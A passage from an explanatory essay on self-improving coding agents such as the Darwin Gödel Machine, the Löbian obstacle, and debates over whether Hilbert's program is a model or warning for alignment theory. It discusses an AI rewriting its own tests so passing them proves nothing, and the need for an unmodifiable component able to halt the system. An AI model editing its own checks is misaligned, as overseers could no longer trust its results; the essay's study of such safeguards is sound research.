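4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

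| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (changes to existing Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

These scores date from May 2025, and most come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now far behind the best models. They show how much an agent could gain from rewriting the code around a fixed model. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5%. Progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change, so the agents had also become better at modifying code.

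The two Polyglot rows show a weakness of testing. The best agent gained 24 percentage points on the tasks used to select it, but only 16.5 on the whole benchmark. A search that keeps agents that score well will partly select for luck on the tasks used to score them.

Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because it relies on a successor's observed performance, so nobody has to infer that the successor's conclusions are true from the fact that it can prove them. But a benchmark may not measure everything that matters. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, and they warn that faults the benchmarks miss could grow over generations. A new version must also be able to fail safely, and the change must be reversible, because testing finds a mistake only after the change is made. The agents in this study ran in isolated environments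 with time limits, and the archive kept the older versions. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower on SWE-bench than their parents, which did no harm in this setting.

Later systems still rely on tests but search for better agents differently. The Huxley–Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It therefore relies less on the assumption that an agent's own coding score predicts how well it can improve itself. In February 2026, *Group-Evolving Agents* added a way for agents to share experience. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

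The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents and maintained its archive. If a system could also rewrite its own tests, passing them would no longer be independent evidence that a change was good. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the use of a component that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. This component would serve a similar role to a proof assistant's kernel, and people would have to establish by other means that it works.

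## Is Hilbert's program a warning or a model for alignment theory?

The Löbian obstacle comes from the same theorems that blocked Hilbert's plan. Researchers have also treated the plan's history as a precedent for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Some see a plan that made a whole subject clearer even though it failed, while others see a warning that a respected research goal may be impossible to reach.

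### Deconfusion

In a 2018 account of MIRI's plans, Nate Soares, then its executive director, called the aim of its research "deconfusion", by which he meant getting to where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example was infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if we subtract infinity from both sides. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor's set theory later gave answers that anyone can learn. If we put eight new objects in front of 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can still number the whole row, so its size has not changed. Subtraction has no single answer, because removing infinitely many numbers may leave none, eight or infinitely many, depending on which ones we remove.

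Soares lists the development of formal foundations for mathematics among his historical examples, and Hilbert's program fits that description. Hilbert's questions about consistency and decidability had negative answers, but answering them required exact definitions of provability and computation that are still in use. The infinity example also shows a limit, since Cantor's theory led to a new confusion, Russell's paradox.

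How well Hilbert's program serves as a model for alignment theory depends on how exact Hilbert's questions were. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) defends the mathematical study of what agents are, and describes Turing as studying computation in order to build better computers. Commenters replied that Turing was answering Hilbert's decision problem, and that his machines proved convenient for other purposes later. Altair welcomed the correction, which weakens the comparison with alignment theory because Hilbert and Ackermann had already stated what Turing had to prove or disprove. Soares wrote in 2018 that naming a problem precisely is "half the battle", and that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem. Hilbert had mostly named his problem precisely, although he never defined "finitary" exactly.

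In his 2016 comments, Soares more modestly hoped that MIRI's work on reflection in HOL would demonstrate "that useful reflection is possible in practice", even though Gödel's theorems make it impossible in full generality. This goal resembles Simpson's partial realization of Hilbert's program. Fallenstein and Kumar's tools are evidence that limited reflection is possible, but not yet that it is useful for programs that replace themselves.

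Soares also reported in 2018 that he had found a solution to the original tiling problem, but he gave no details because MIRI had recently decided to share less of its research. Outsiders therefore cannot check the solution, whereas Gödel was able to discover what was wrong with Hilbert's plans because Hilbert had published them.

### Could safe AI be impossible?

Gödel had already announced his first theorem in Königsberg when Hilbert declared in the same city that "we shall know". Some writers on AI risk take this as a warning to their field. They add the example of perpetual motion, which inventors pursued for centuries, and argue that a founder's confidence is no evidence that a problem has a solution. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a rigorous argument that people can control advanced AI, even in principle. Those who share this worry want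 researchers to spend some effort looking for a proof that control is impossible.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2006 that such a proof might show that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times while keeping the total probability of failure knowably low. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not imply this, because they limit what a theory can prove about its own proofs and do not set a minimum probability that a rewritten AI will fail.

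Even an endless series of rewrites can have a small total chance of failure, if the risk shrinks fast enough from one rewrite to the next. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of the first hundred does is about 63%. But if the chance is 1 in 1,000 for the first rewrite and halves each time, the total is at most 1 in 500. Nobody knows how to establish shrinking limits like these for a real AI system, but none of these theorems rules them out.

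Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure decides, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a given non-trivial condition for alignment. As with other programs, this does not rule out a proof for a particular model. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever sets a heater above 25 degrees, but a program whose last step replaces any higher setting with 25 never does, whatever the rest of the program computes.

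Melo and colleagues add that a machine can list provably aligned AI systems built from a finite set of operations that people have proved aligned. They conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of trying to impose it on an arbitrary model afterwards. This advice about what to build assumes that something safe exists and that someone can write down the condition it must meet. Writing down that condition is far harder for alignment than for a heater.

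Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed neural network that handles inputs of limited length in a limited number of steps, because one could in principle test every input. In practice, there are far too many inputs to test.

The warning therefore depends on the analogy between Hilbert's program and alignment theory. It is still a good reason to look for impossibility proofs, but the history does not suggest that this search has to be a separate project, since Gödel found his theorems while trying to contribute to Hilbert's program.

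### Is the obstacle only about theorem provers?

A different objection is that the logical difficulties come from the choice of model. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued in *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* that important theoretical results are often easy to find in neglected areas. He cited work on probabilities that describe themselves as an example. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on program verification, objected in the comments that MIRI had oversold this result and that the Löbian obstacle was a misguided problem. He wrote that people predict their own behaviour without solving it, and that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

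Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result, but replied that people can have an ability that nobody understands. No known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Fallenstein answered that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. An agent may be able to analyse its successor's code well and still be unable to infer "this is safe" from "it has a proof that this is safe".

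Steinhardt pointed out that an AI chooses its own successor, so it can choose one that is easy to check. He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and listing every transition between groups that the successor might allow. For a water tank, the groups could be "low", "normal", "high" and "overflowing". If no series of listed transitions leads from the present state to "overflowing", the successor is safe, and a computer can easily check this.

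Fallenstein thought this would work for ordinary programs but not for a long line of successors. The millionth machine may use design principles that only its immediate predecessor understands, so the first machine can justify starting the line only with a general argument that each machine approves only safe successors. If the first machine acts on proofs, that argument requires reflection.

Fallenstein explained why a machine would need proofs by imagining a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to improve itself through billions of small changes. To have a 99% chance of making a billion changes without a serious error, the emulation must keep the risk of one to about 1 in 100 billion per change. Fallenstein doubted that ordinary human judgement could achieve this, and knew of no method except formal proof that might.

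Steinhardt mainly complained that the argument was abstract, while every concrete example he could think of suggested the opposite. Fallenstein admitted to having no realistic example, since nobody could yet write down any general AI.

Fallenstein was right about the logic. Steinhardt's doubts about practice have held up better, because systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine improve their code without proving anything about it. But their tests are far from achieving an error rate as low as 1 in 100 billion, so they do not resolve Fallenstein's concern about very long sequences of rewrites.

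Reviewers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, raised similar objections in 2016. One expected real agents to rely on heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) and to use logic only occasionally. Soares replied that a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably fail too, and that self-reference also causes trouble outside logic. The same reviewer suggested just adding reflection axioms enough times to cover any finite number of successors. Soares answered that MIRI did not have arithmetical agents that lacked only a choice of some large number. MIRI regarded the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning.

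He agreed, however, that agents that reason with probabilities would probably avoid the problem, as people more or less do. The remaining disagreement was about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of how AI systems reason, and whether basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first. The reviewers' doubts on the second point were justified, since companies later built their leading systems by training neural networks.

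### What is the theory supposed to provide?

Part of the dispute arose because MIRI's supporters gave different reasons for the same research. Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four of them:

| Argument | What the research should provide | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | some useful knowledge, for example about how faulty decision procedures fail | it may speed up AI more than it improves safety |
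| Deconfusion | clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | imprecise ideas are too many steps away from a working system |
| Precise specification | an exact theory from which to build at least one safe system | good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | an exact theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do | the same, and the goal is more ambitious |

All the arguments except the first imply that alignment is hopeless without this research. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to assume it. The difference matters because Rice's theorem rules out an exact method for predicting every program, but does not prevent specifying a single safe one.

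An exact theory may also be useless in practice. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer can run and that did not seem to have helped anyone working on real systems. By contrast, Turing's definition of computation, which came from logic, describes actual computers closely enough that programmers can use theorems about his machines.

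The 2025 exchange over *Agent foundations* was mainly about whether agents are as easy to formalize as computation. Altair wrote that once people had a good definition of computation, they could work out much of the theory without experiments, and he hoped the same would hold for agents. An anonymous critic called this a selection effect, because people remember the formal ideas that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that did not. The commenter aysja replied that most experiments are forgettable too, and that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many central scientific concepts. The critic answered that scientists had accepted those concepts only after testing them.

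Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, whose objects are also out of reach of experiments. A third, Mateusz Bagiński, thought agents might resemble complex systems, where one can prove some neat theorems but has to simulate much of the behaviour. Altair accepted that a theory of agents would eventually have to make testable predictions about existing systems, but after more than three years of work did not yet have one to test.

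The same disagreement appears in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment research. One commenter doubted that there could be theories of intelligence like those of physics. A reply pointed out that people could have said the same about mathematical reasoning before Turing. The commenter whom the FairBot paper cites for its main result saw little connection between this research and the AI systems now in development, but valued it as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

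Von Neumann (1947) warned in *The Mathematician* that a mathematical subject far from its empirical source may split into "a multitude of insignificant branches", and thought the only remedy was to return to the source. This danger applies to alignment theory. He also observed that theoretical physicists usually get their problems from experiments and have to solve them, whereas mathematicians who get stuck can turn to something else. Alignment theorists, like those physicists, have a practical problem they cannot drop, but so far they have few observations that show which of their definitions are wrong.

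### Where the comparison fails

Hilbert set a clear test for his program. As Zach explains, he held that a theory's consistency was enough to justify using it, and he asked for a finitary proof of that consistency. Gödel's theorem could count against the program because Hilbert had set this test. Deconfusion has no comparable test. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. The tiling problem was an exception, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had listed the properties they wanted, and Weaver could prove that one of them was unattainable.

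Mathematicians also did not need the result. Von Neumann considered Hilbert's program "essentially hopeless" after Gödel, but reported that most mathematicians kept using classical mathematics because it was elegant and useful. He thought its foundation was at least as sound as the evidence for the electron. Even before Gödel, many had admitted that Brouwer and Weyl seemed to be right but kept using classical methods, probably hoping that someone else would justify them later. Glasman argues that set theory survived partly because its opponents had already lost their influence.

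AI developers have likewise gone ahead without a theory of how their systems reason. This was a small risk for mathematicians, because they could have changed the axioms in response to a new contradiction, as they did after Russell's paradox. Developers are in a similar position when they can undo a change to an AI system, but the mistakes that MIRI fears most would leave nobody able to correct them.

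Hilbert also had no deadline. He asked for a consistency proof in 1900, and the thirty-one-year wait for Gödel's answer harmed nobody. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential", because MIRI wanted to resolve the main confusions before anyone built AI with human-level generality. MIRI has since closed its agent foundations team. AI systems that prove hard theorems may now shorten the wait for an answer, but only after someone has stated the question exactly.

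Even if Hilbert's program resembled alignment theory more closely, it would be only one case, and it is famous because its failure produced so much. A forecast based on a single precedent depends on which one is chosen, since many people thought both perpetual motion and powered flight were impossible and were wrong about flight. Hilbert's program shows that a plan can fail and still leave a field with better concepts. Estimating how often this happens would also require counting the formal programs that failed and produced nothing useful.
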